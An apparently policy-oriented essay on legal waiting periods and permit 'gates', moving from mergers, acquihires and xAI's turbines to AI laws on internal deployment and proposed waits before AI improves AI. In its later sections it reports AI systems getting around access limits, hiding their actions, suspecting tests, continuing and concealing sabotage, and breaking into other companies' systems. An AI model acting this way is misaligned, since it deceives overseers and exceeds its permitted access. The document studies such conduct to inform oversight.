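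The months of talks may even have helped Italy, which didn't hold back its preparations. Ethiopia took the rule seriously and gave up some of its own. Its emperor, Haile Selassie, kept his troops back from the border to avoid giving Italy an excuse to attack. In July, Britain stopped licensing arms exports to both countries, which hurt Ethiopia far more because Italy had its own arms factories.

Italy prepared freely because Article 12 did not forbid it, then broke the rule by attacking two months early. Four days after the invasion, the Council found that Italy had gone to war in violation of the article. League members imposed economic sanctions in November but left out oil, and Italian troops took the capital the following May. A freeze on troop movements would have dealt with the preparations, but only if someone had been willing to enforce it, and the weak sanctions suggest that nobody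 was.

Bryan's theory also depends on why countries fight. A delay might stop a government acting in anger after a border clash. But Mussolini had already decided on war and was using the clash as a pretext, so he had no anger that a delay could calm.

### Hiring a company's staff instead of buying it

The American merger rule applies to purchases of a company's shares or assets. Hiring its employees is not a purchase, and a license that leaves the owner free to license others generally isn't one either. A large company can therefore get much of what a merger would provide without giving notice or waiting.

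In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the AI startup Inflection, and most of the startup's staff. It paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to Inflection's technology. Inflection continued under new management with a different business.

In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the license, amounted to a merger under British law. It found that the team and its know-how were enough to make up a business, and that Microsoft had taken them over. It cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany to give the authority jurisdiction.

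The British decision came almost six months after Suleyman's team had moved. Companies in the UK usually don't have to notify the authority of a merger or wait before completing one, so the authority could act only after the move. It could probably have imposed conditions if it had found harm, but separating a team from its new employer is harder than stopping it from moving, because people can't be ordered back to their old jobs.

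Later deals were much larger. Meta spent about $15 billion in 2025 on a deal that brought it the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). On December 24, 2025, the chip company Nvidia and its smaller competitor Groq announced a $20 billion deal. In a letter to Nvidia, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) describe the deal as a non-exclusive license to Groq's chip designs and the hiring of many key employees, including the chief executive. They quote a description of the deal as giving Nvidia "all of Groq's assets" and argue that it appears designed to escape antitrust scrutiny.

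An ordinary purchase of that size would have required notice and at least the standard 30-day wait, and it might have led to a much longer investigation. Nvidia had been through one after it agreed to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion in September 2020. It gave up 17 months later, in February 2022, after the FTC had sued to stop the deal. A 30-day wait is short by comparison, so the companies may be avoiding the investigation much more than the delay.

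These deals are the clearest examples of substitution among the six cases, though they don't give the buyer everything. A non-exclusive license lets the startup sell the same technology to others, employees can refuse to move, and the startup may survive as a weaker competitor. Big technology companies still increasingly use such deals to get scarce AI talent, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026).

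American officials have started to respond. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were using these deals to get around merger review. The Justice Department is investigating whether the structure of the Groq deal improperly avoided antitrust scrutiny, according to PYMNTS, which cites press reports. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, has stressed the importance of "looking past formal transaction structure", according to the law firm Proskauer. This is the British approach, and it could discourage future deals. But deals that companies have already carried out would be investigated afterwards instead of having to wait beforehand, which is the situation Congress created the merger gate to end.

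### Turbines before permits

Unlike the merger rule, the American air-permit rule also delays some preparation. Under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review program, a company needs a permit before it starts building a major new source of air pollution. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026), the ban covers certain permanent work on polluting equipment, such as installing supports and foundations or laying underground pipes. A company may therefore not be allowed to put everything but the turbine in place while it waits for its permit.

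Elon Musk's AI company xAI didn't wait for permits. In 2024 it turned an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center called Colossus within months. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in trailer-mounted gas turbines, maintaining that temporary turbines did not need a permit. In July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, though environmental groups had counted as many as 35 on the site.

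xAI did the same on a larger scale for its next data center, Colossus 2, with turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported in July, citing messages between the company and regulators, that xAI had installed 59 turbines for the project without federal clean air permits.

The turbines were a substitute for grid power, which would have come more slowly. But with the air permit, xAI went ahead with what looked very much like the gated act and argued that the permit requirement didn't apply, rather than preparing or finding a substitute.

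The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the Mississippi turbines. Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026) reported in October that a judge had refused the federal government's attempt to step in and have the case dismissed. On October 30 the judge, Debra Brown, also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

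Even if the NAACP wins, the ruling will come too late to prevent much of the pollution. SpaceXAI said in July that it would need a year to remove all the unpermitted turbines (Campbell 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*). By then the turbines will have powered the data center while computing capacity was scarce and very valuable. A fine would have to be large to make waiting for permits the better choice.

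In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to redefine when construction begins, so that companies could build the non-polluting parts of a project before they have a permit. Deceleration's *Data Centers Could Start Construction Before Receiving Air Permits* lists piping, wiring and cement pads among these parts. Polluting equipment would still need a permit first, according to the law firm Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026). The proposal would therefore not have covered xAI's turbines. The EPA does not appear to have finalized the proposal.

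The change could save developers a lot of time. Suppose a permit takes 12 months, the foundations and pipes take eight, and installing the turbines takes two. If all the work has to wait for the permit, the plant is ready after 22 months. If the developer can finish the foundations and pipes during the review, it is ready after 14. The same 12-month review then delays the project by four months instead of 12.

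Critics quoted by Deceleration object that building first would increase the pressure on regulators to approve the permit. Rejecting a half-built plant, unlike rejecting a plan, leaves the company with a large loss and the town with an abandoned site. A weaker form of this worry applies to vaccines, since a government that has paid for millions of doses would rather not throw them away. The White House pressed the FDA hard to move faster, but the agency still held out for its two months of data.

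### What six chosen cases can support

The vaccine case shows that a wait can constrain an organization even when it has plenty else to do. Pfizer had thousands of people working on its vaccine and could manufacture as much as it liked, but it still filed later than it otherwise might have. The license-and-hire deals show that delaying an act doesn't reliably delay what the organization wanted from it.

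These cases can't show how often either result occurs, because they are well known partly for the striking things the organizations did. A company that gives notice, waits and closes its deal rarely makes the news. American firms reported 2,006 mergers in fiscal 2025, and anyone who judged the merger rule by Nvidia and Groq alone would badly underestimate how often firms follow it.

The count of Taft-Hartley injunctions covers every use of the law, but it doesn't show how much the 80 days achieved, because presidents seek injunctions in unusually serious disputes and nobody knows how many of those would have settled without one. The vaccine estimate is more reliable because Pfizer and the FDA recorded when each part of the application was ready. The evidence for Italy is Mussolini's order, and the only evidence for xAI is that the turbines were running before any permit arrived.

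People also made the decisions in all six cases, and they often needed other people's cooperation. Microsoft had to persuade Inflection's staff to move, and Mussolini had to ship an army to East Africa. AI-run organizations might find and carry out substitutes much faster, but these cases contain no direct evidence of that. Some waits would be just as hard for them to shorten. For example, if a vaccine trial needs two months of follow-up, analyzing the data faster doesn't shorten those two months.

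## What must be true of an act before it can be gated?

The American merger rule delays the purchase of a startup but not the hiring of its staff, and the League of Nations barred an early attack but not the sending of troopships beforehand. In both cases lawmakers had to pick one act to delay, and that choice caused some of the problems that followed. Some acts are much better suited to gating than others. For those that are poorly suited, a government may do better to let people act and make them pay for any harm they cause.

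### Why stop an act before it happens?

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three times at which a government can intervene. It can prevent an act, for example by fencing a reservoir to keep polluters out. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can wait for harm and make the person responsible pay, which is how most accident law works.

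Waiting for harm takes less work than judging every dangerous act, because most dangerous behavior doesn't cause any harm. Shavell thinks courts could plausibly face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge every act that might lead to an accident. Officials also need to know less if they wait. An official who has no idea how likely someone is to step on an exposed wire can't set a sensible fine for leaving it there, but an injury is evidence of the danger.

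Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, weighs four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether the government or the people acting know more about the risk, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each method costs to run. Inability to pay can stop liability from deterring a harmful act. Suppose an act has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, and the person doing it gains 50. The expected harm is 100, twice the gain. If the person pays only when harm occurs, someone with less than 500 to lose will still go ahead, because their expected loss is less than 50. A fine of 100 imposed every time for the act itself, whether or not harm occurs, deters anyone with more than 50 to lose.

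A fine has little effect on someone who has nothing to lose or doesn't expect to be caught, so Shavell favors prevention in those cases. For frontier AI companies, the considerations conflict. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that the companies that build AI models hold most of the knowledge about them, which is a reason to penalize harm after it happens. But the worst outcomes might cost more than any company could pay, which would be a reason to act earlier. A government can also do both, and Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that liability and regulation together generally work better than either alone.

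The main cost of acting early is that it affects many people who would have done no harm. In a simple model by Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, penalties for acts deter no better than penalties for harm, but they punish more people. A gate has a similar cost even when nobody breaks the rule. In fiscal 2025, about 110 merger deals went through the American gate for each one the agencies challenged. If notice and waiting cost the average deal $100,000, the gate has to prevent about $11 million of harm per challenged deal to be worthwhile. (That leaves out any harmful deals that firms never proposed because they expected a challenge.)

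### Seven conditions

Even if stopping an act beforehand would be worth the cost, a gate is likely to fail unless:

1. a rule can name the act;
2. the act happens at a moment that someone can date;
3. someone outside the organization can see it coming;
4. officials can trace it to whoever is doing it;
5. it passes through a person or firm able to refuse it;
6. no ungated act does the same job; and
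7. the harm comes after the act instead of building up before it.

Some acts are hard to define clearly enough to gate. Shavell notes that regulators require hotels to have sprinklers but normally don't regulate how much wood they keep in the basement, because regulators can't easily judge how much is too much. If a hotel needed permission for "unsafe storage", neither the manager nor the inspector would know when the rule applied. Lawmakers can sometimes gate a broader act that is easier to define, but they will then catch more harmless people. For example, a government that can't tell who will threaten someone with a gun could ban carrying guns altogether, though Shavell suggests it may do better to punish the people who brandish them.

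A waiting period needs a day on which to start, and some acts don't have one even though they are easy to name. A hotel installs its sprinklers once, and an inspector can check them at any time afterwards. The owner of a barbecue grill, however, has to use it safely all summer, and Shavell observes that regulating this would often take expensive, continuous monitoring. A 60-day wait before "using a grill unsafely" would have no starting day. A wait before buying a grill would have one, but a regulator couldn't infer much from the purchase about how the owner will use the grill.

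Breaking a contract is an identifiable act that happens at a definite time, but outsiders rarely know about it in advance. A supplier may suddenly decide to sell to someone else, or may forget to ship the goods. Shavell finds it hard even to imagine a legal system that regularly stepped in before a breach. Merger officials avoid this problem because the firms notify them beforehand. That works only if the organization plans the act far enough ahead to give notice, so it can't cover a forgotten shipment.

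Unlike a fence, a legal waiting period doesn't stop people whom nobody can identify, since nothing physical prevents them from ignoring it. Shavell's reason for fencing the reservoir is that polluters there may be difficult to catch. If a town replaced the fence with a 60-day notice requirement for dumping waste, the worst polluters wouldn't give notice, and the town wouldn't know whom to fine.

People willing to break a rule may still need someone else's help to do it. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) examines when the law should penalize private parties, such as a company's accountants or lawyers, who could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate. A bad driver doesn't need anyone's cooperation. A government could put a police officer in every car to prevent speeding, but as Shavell says, that would be absurdly expensive. Stopping dangerous cargo at a tunnel's tollgate is much cheaper,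 because every truck using the tunnel has to pass through it.

A gatekeeper's refusal must also make the act harder to carry out. According to *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), gatekeepers' success against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily people can get around the honest ones. If one accountant in twenty will sign anything, a fraudster refused by the others need only make a few more phone calls. Merging firms are easy to find and can usually pay a fine, which is probably why the merger gate can work largely without outside gatekeepers.

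Some organizations get around a gate by choosing a different act, as Microsoft did when it hired most of Inflection's staff. Nearly every act has a substitute, so whether an act can be gated depends on how much of its benefit the substitute provides and whether the substitute poses the same danger.

A gate that meets the first six conditions can hold an act back, but this does little good if the harm has already happened. Suppose riders have worn a trail through a desert, and the land agency must wait 60 days before officially opening it. The opening has a name, a date and an agency that can refuse it, but the riders have already packed down the soil and driven off the animals.

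### Law that reaches only separate acts

American courts have faced a version of this problem in lawsuits against the government. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, generally lets people sue over a particular "agency action". Two cases about public land involving the Bureau of Land Management depended on what that phrase covers.

The first was the U.S. Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation*. An environmental group challenged the bureau's "land withdrawal review program", its continuing review of restrictions on the use of public land, some of which barred mining. The group alleged that the bureau was breaking the law throughout the program, for example by failing to give public notice or prepare adequate environmental studies. The Court said that this might be true, but that the program was no more a single agency action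 than the Defense Department's "weapons procurement program" was. It consisted of "continuing (and thus constantly changing)" operations, including about 1,250 separate decisions. The group had to challenge a particular decision that harmed it.

The second case, *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), concerned an agency's failure to act. Congress had told the bureau to manage possible wilderness areas without impairing their suitability for protection. Environmental groups argued that the bureau had broken this duty by letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that judges can order an agency to take a discrete action that the law requires, such as issuing regulations by a deadline, but not to comply with a broad duty in general. Otherwise judges would have to decide whether the agency was complying, which would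 draw them into supervising its everyday work.

The Utah groups also lost on a point that bears even more directly on gates. Federal law required the bureau to do an environmental study before approving its plan for an area. Vehicle use later increased in some places, and the groups wanted the bureau to consider whether it needed a further study. The Court held that approving the plan was the act that required a study, and that once the bureau had approved it, no act remained that could require another.

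These rulings limit judges more than they limit the government as a whole. The Court said in *Lujan* that improvements to a whole program normally come from the department or from Congress, and that Congress can give courts a wider role. An agency with its own inspectors can supervise continuous conduct more closely than a court that decides one dispute at a time. A waiting period is limited in the same way as the court, because it can only delay a particular act.

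### Creating an act to hold back

When conduct is continuous, lawmakers can often create a distinct act to gate by requiring permission. A restaurant operates every day, but its owner applies to open it on a particular date, and the city can keep it closed until the kitchen passes inspection. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* (2014), American agencies issue millions of permits for things that businesses otherwise couldn't lawfully do.

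An expiry date makes the decision come up again. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) gives the example of Clean Water Act permits, which last at most five years. An agency may have to hold a public hearing to revoke a general permit early, but it can let one lapse by doing nothing. Expiry therefore puts the burden of acting on whoever wants the conduct to continue.

When permits expire, even harmless holders have to apply again. Suppose 10,000 businesses hold five-year licenses and an official needs 20 working days to review each renewal. About 2,000 licenses come up each year, so the agency needs 160 officials working 250 days each. With one-year licenses, it would need 800. Longer licenses require fewer officials, but they give holders more time to change what they do between reviews. Refusing a renewal may also be harder than refusing a first application, because by then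 the business has employees and customers.

Registration can create a similar moment for a product that keeps changing. American law already requires sellers to register pesticides and securities offerings, and Hadfield proposes a register for the most advanced AI models. Before deploying a model, a developer would tell the government in confidence how much compute and data it had used, how it had tested the model and what risks were known. The model wouldn't have to meet any standard. Lawmakers could go further and start a waiting period each time a company registers a new version.

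They would then have to define what counts as a new version. If every change counts, a company that corrects a spelling mistake has to file and wait. If only large changes count, a company can avoid filing by splitting a large change into many small ones. Hadfield thinks the disclosures ideally shouldn't be a major burden, but filing them for every minor revision could become one.

Lawmakers can deal with small steps by adding them up. The mining regulations that the Supreme Court described in *Lujan* required miners to get approval before starting operations that would disturb a total of five acres or more. Miners who would disturb less only had to notify the bureau, and people whose activities did negligible damage didn't have to do either.

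Someone has to keep the running total, and a limit on it gives people a reason to stop just short. Ten miners who each disturb 4.9 acres together affect 49 acres without any of them needing approval. The act that exceeds the limit may be no more harmful than the earlier ones, whose damage is already done. A lower limit lets officials intervene earlier, but they also have to review more people who would never have done much damage.

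If nobody is already in a position to refuse an act, the law can create an intermediary who is. Hadfield proposes penalizing commercial buyers who fail to check that an AI model is registered, much as employers face penalties for failing to check that a new employee may legally work. Developers would then have to register to find customers, and the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. Buyers might have to check the registration every time they send the model a request, even a harmless one. The method also doesn't work when a company uses its own model internally, because there is no buyer to do the check.

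An intermediary who loses nothing by saying yes is a weak barrier. Eckstein and Shapira, who studied the outside advisers that help companies comply with the law, write that these gatekeepers are rarely accountable when compliance fails. Heavy penalties could make intermediaries stricter, but they might then turn away legitimate customers to be safe.

Biber and Ruhl would reduce the burden on harmless people by reserving individual review mainly for activities that are both risky and different from case to case. For similar, low-risk activities, an agency can issue a general permit, which lets anyone who meets its conditions go ahead. Some general permits require applicants to file a notice of intent, after which they may act unless the agency intervenes. General permits help small firms most, because working out the rules and filling in the forms costs a small business nearly as much as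 a large one.

Low risk has to mean low in total as well as in each case. The Clean Water Act allows general permits for filling in wetlands only where both are true. Biber and Ruhl warn that if a general permit doesn't require notice, the agency has no information about who is acting. Regulators have sometimes issued permits after the fact to surface coal mine developers who might not have known that the rules covered them. Those permits made the work legal but came too late to delay or prevent it.

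## Do AI laws built around product release reach what companies do inside?

AI companies often use a new model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, as Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary. A law triggered by release would not apply during those months, and would never apply to a model the company kept for itself.

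Models available only inside a company can still affect outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own report found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

### What sets off each law

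None of the main AI laws makes a company wait a fixed time before using or releasing a model. They mostly require the company to assess risks and disclose what it finds.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main trigger | Requirements for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August | Placing a model on the EU market, or putting an AI system into service there | Probably risk assessment and incident reports, but the Act's reach is unsettled |
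| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Making a model available to a third party | Risk assessment, quarterly confidential summaries and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California, plus registration of the developer | Much the same as in California |
| Federal order and testing agreements | Voluntary | A planned public release | None |
| Federal AIREA bill | Proposed in September 2025 | Release outside the developer's custody | Handing over material on request |

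Much of the EU AI Act's wording concerns markets because the Act has its roots in product-safety law. A company places a general-purpose model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there, whether or not anyone pays. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, the strictest duties apply to models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations and to others that the EU's AI Office designates. Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

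A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the Act's details, and companies can follow it to show compliance. Anthropic has signed it, according to Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU*. Under the Code, a company may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company defines acceptable risk and decides whether its own model qualifies, so this condition may do little to limit internal work. The company also chooses when to stop testing. Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that nobody compels companies to disclose such choices.

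Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million on companies that neglect these duties, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

California's SB 53 applies its most extensive requirements only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a transparency report before making a new model available to others, but they could publish the report and release the model on the same day.

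SB 53 deals with internal use separately. According to Kwon and Casper, large developers must explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

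New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical to California's law, but it allows 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew every two years. This requirement reaches work inside the company, but developers register themselves and not each model, so a registered company can train and use several new models before it has to file again.

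A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, starts in 2027 and, unlike the California and New York laws, requires outside evaluation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The White House briefly considered making companies submit their most capable models for review before release. The executive order it issued in June 2026 instead set up a voluntary arrangement, CSIS reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let a federal center test models before public release. On June 12 the government issued a binding order that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but it set no period of testing before use.

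### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws and the AIREA bill as they stood in January 2026. They found all four had unclear scope, relied on assessments that could quickly go out of date, and gave regulators too little information about internal systems.

The scope of the state laws depends on the word "extensively", which neither statute defines. It could refer to how long a company uses a model, how many people use it or how much the company relies on the results. A company could have hundreds of engineers try out a model for a month and still claim to be testing it.

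AIREA would forbid a developer that refused to cooperate with federal evaluators from deploying its model, which is the strictest condition on deployment among the four. But the bill defines deployment as letting the model out of the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that only wanted to use its model internally.

To keep assessments current, the EU Code requires a new one when certain events, such as giving a model more tools, materially change the model's capabilities. The state laws combine quarterly summaries with criteria that each company writes for itself. In both systems, the company largely decides which changes matter.

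Suppose a company reports any update that improves a model's performance by more than 10%, and each of its weekly updates improves performance by 3%. No single update is large enough to report, but after 13 weeks the model performs 47% better. If the company had to compare each version with the last one it assessed, it would pass the 10% limit in the fourth week. Small updates would then count together, though the regulator would still depend on the company to measure the improvement honestly.

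Regulators lack information partly because an internal model has no customers to complain about it and no outside researchers to study it. Officials may also need to know how powerful a model is to show that a law applies, yet have no right to ask until it does. They will learn from New York's register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use. Both states receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test data, and neither law sets up a way to check the summaries. California protects employees who report dangers, but New York's law does not.

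Kwon and Casper suggest that a law could apply based on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work. A law could also apply once the company has used a set amount of compute running the model, which would give the rule a definite starting day. But total compute tracks risk only loosely. A model that answers millions of harmless questions from staff would reach the limit long before one that spends a week redesigning the company's security.

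### Does "own use" bring internal models under the EU Act?

Kwon and Casper thought the EU AI Act probably covers most internal use, relying on an earlier version of Pistillo's argument, but Pistillo himself calls the question open.

The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its staff in Paris an AI system for writing code seems to fit that definition.

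However, the Act distinguishes an AI system from the model inside it, and for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. To address this, Pistillo cites Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act. Under that recital, when a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model can't do much for a company until someone connects it to code, tools and computers, so most serious internal use would qualify.

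The Act also applies to foreign companies when people use their systems' output in the EU. A company that used an AI system in California to do research and sent the results to colleagues in Paris might be covered. If it kept both the system and the results in California, the case for coverage would be much weaker.

The company could also cite Recital 97 in its defense. Under that recital, the company's duties don't apply if it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A tool for booking meeting rooms would probably qualify. A model that helps engineers build next year's commercial model is a harder case, because it may not be essential if they could have built the product more slowly without it.

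A company might also rely on the Act's exemption for AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo replies that the Act separates scientific research from product research, and he uses EU chemicals law to explain the difference. That law limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a model that speeds up the training of commercial models would not.

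Pistillo concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale. EU privacy law treats some privately funded technological development as scientific research. The word "solely" is probably the greater obstacle for the company, because a frontier model that writes code, drafts emails and runs experiments has several purposes, even if one of them is scientific.

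The Act separately exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system into service. Pistillo finds it unclear which activities this covers. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that one of Google's Gemini models accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. If such a model were not yet in service, its developer might try to claim the exemption even though the test had reached other companies' systems. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of how the EU enforces its rules.

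The EU amended the Act in July 2026, after Pistillo had finished his commentary. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new bans and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes. The last of these is relevant to internal use because the AI Office now has sole responsibility for overseeing AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Most internal systems at frontier companies fit that description. The amendment makes it clearer who would supervise these systems but doesn't seem to have settled whether the Act applies to them. In September, Andrš still treated that as a question and thought companies couldn't assume their in-house models were out of scope.

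Kwon and Casper's account of the EU needs more updating, because they wrote before the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An employee could now tell the office about a model it didn't know to ask about. Routine reporting still covers internal models in less detail, because the Code ties its detailed reports to placing a model on the market.

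If Pistillo is right, companies must assess and reduce the risks of many models they never sell. But they would still be allowed to finish assessing a model and start using it on the same day.

### One day of tests before internal use

The best-documented check on internal use so far was a 24-hour hold that a company set for itself. In February 2026, before putting Claude Mythos Preview into its internal agent tools, Anthropic set aside a day to look for signs that the model might act against its developers' intentions. These tools let a model carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, found no reason to stop and went ahead.

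Anthropic later reviewed how well the window had worked. It acknowledged that the tests had missed the most concerning behaviors, which emerged only in later, monitored use (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). The company had been particularly worried about long tasks with network access, which were hard to test thoroughly in so short a time.

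Anthropic's published account of the model describes early versions that took reckless or deceptive steps to finish assigned tasks. Some went beyond their instructions, got around access limits or tried to hide what they had done. Nearly all the severe incidents involved these versions. The company considered the final model greatly improved, though not entirely free of such behavior.

California's law was already in force, and giving the model to staff across the company would probably have counted as extensive internal use. Anthropic therefore had to review its risk assessments as part of the decision, but the law didn't specify how long the assessments should take. By April, the company had released the model to selected outside organizations. A quarterly summary might not have reached the state until after that release.

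A company can learn a lot in a day about how a model handles short tasks, because it can test many copies at once. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a test of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. If each task takes an hour, 1,250 copies can run 30,000 tasks in a day. With a ten-day wait, 125 copies could run the same number, so the company would need fewer computers but would learn nothing more.

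Running a thousand copies of a model for 24 hours doesn't test how it behaves late in a week-long task, because each copy completes only the first day. If a model misbehaves only after it has run into several obstacles or gained access to several systems, the test may end too soon to show it. Anthropic's later promise of a 14-day wait leaves time for a week-long task and for a second attempt after the testers have learned from the first.

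A test of any length may miss some behavior, because the model can behave differently in a test than in real work. Mythos Preview showed signs of suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests, usually without saying so. The rate was especially high in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with great autonomy, where accurate results would be most useful.

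Testers also have to think of the situations in which a model would misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview ordinary research tasks and did not see it begin any sabotage. When the institute started the model partway through an act of sabotage, the model continued twice as often as earlier models did and mostly concealed what it was doing. A longer wait gives testers more time to think of situations like this one, but thousands of employees using the model for real work will create others that the testers did not try.

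Anthropic's experience is a single case, and the company designed the tests, made the decision and reviewed the result. But it had little reason to exaggerate its own failure, so its admission that the tests missed the worst behavior is fairly credible. The day of testing may still have been worthwhile, because the assessments could have found something bad enough to stop the launch. Nobody knows how much more a two-week window would have caught.

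Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that testing before use is necessary but shouldn't be the main form of control. They favor introducing a model in stages, monitoring it in use and requiring periodic reauthorization. Stages would also create more steps that a rule could delay. A company might start by giving 20 employees a model without network access, then have to stop and review the records before expanding to 200 employees, and again before connecting the model to the internet.

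The first 20 employees would still be testing the model on real work, and a dangerous behavior that the tests missed could do some damage. It could do much more if the company waited once and then gave every employee the model with full network access.

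## How much would a 60-to-90-day wait slow AI research?

Anthropic's 24-hour hold gave testers time to look for dangerous behavior before the company's staff began using a model. On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed a much longer wait, meant instead to limit how fast AI can improve AI.

### The proposal and Anthropic's trial

Under the law that Amodei outlines, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait substantially longer.

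He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. He describes it as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without people intervening or understanding the work. He thinks AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. He compares the wait to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction.

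Part of this loop is already running. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it has reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

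Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment, and Amodei says it may get longer. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend). Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

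### Estimates of the delay

Two sets of estimates appeared within two days of the essay. The first two rows below show the AI Futures Project's estimates, from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The project is a group that forecasts AI development. Gould and Bostock ran their own calculation with the group's simulation, and their estimates are in the third row.

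| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
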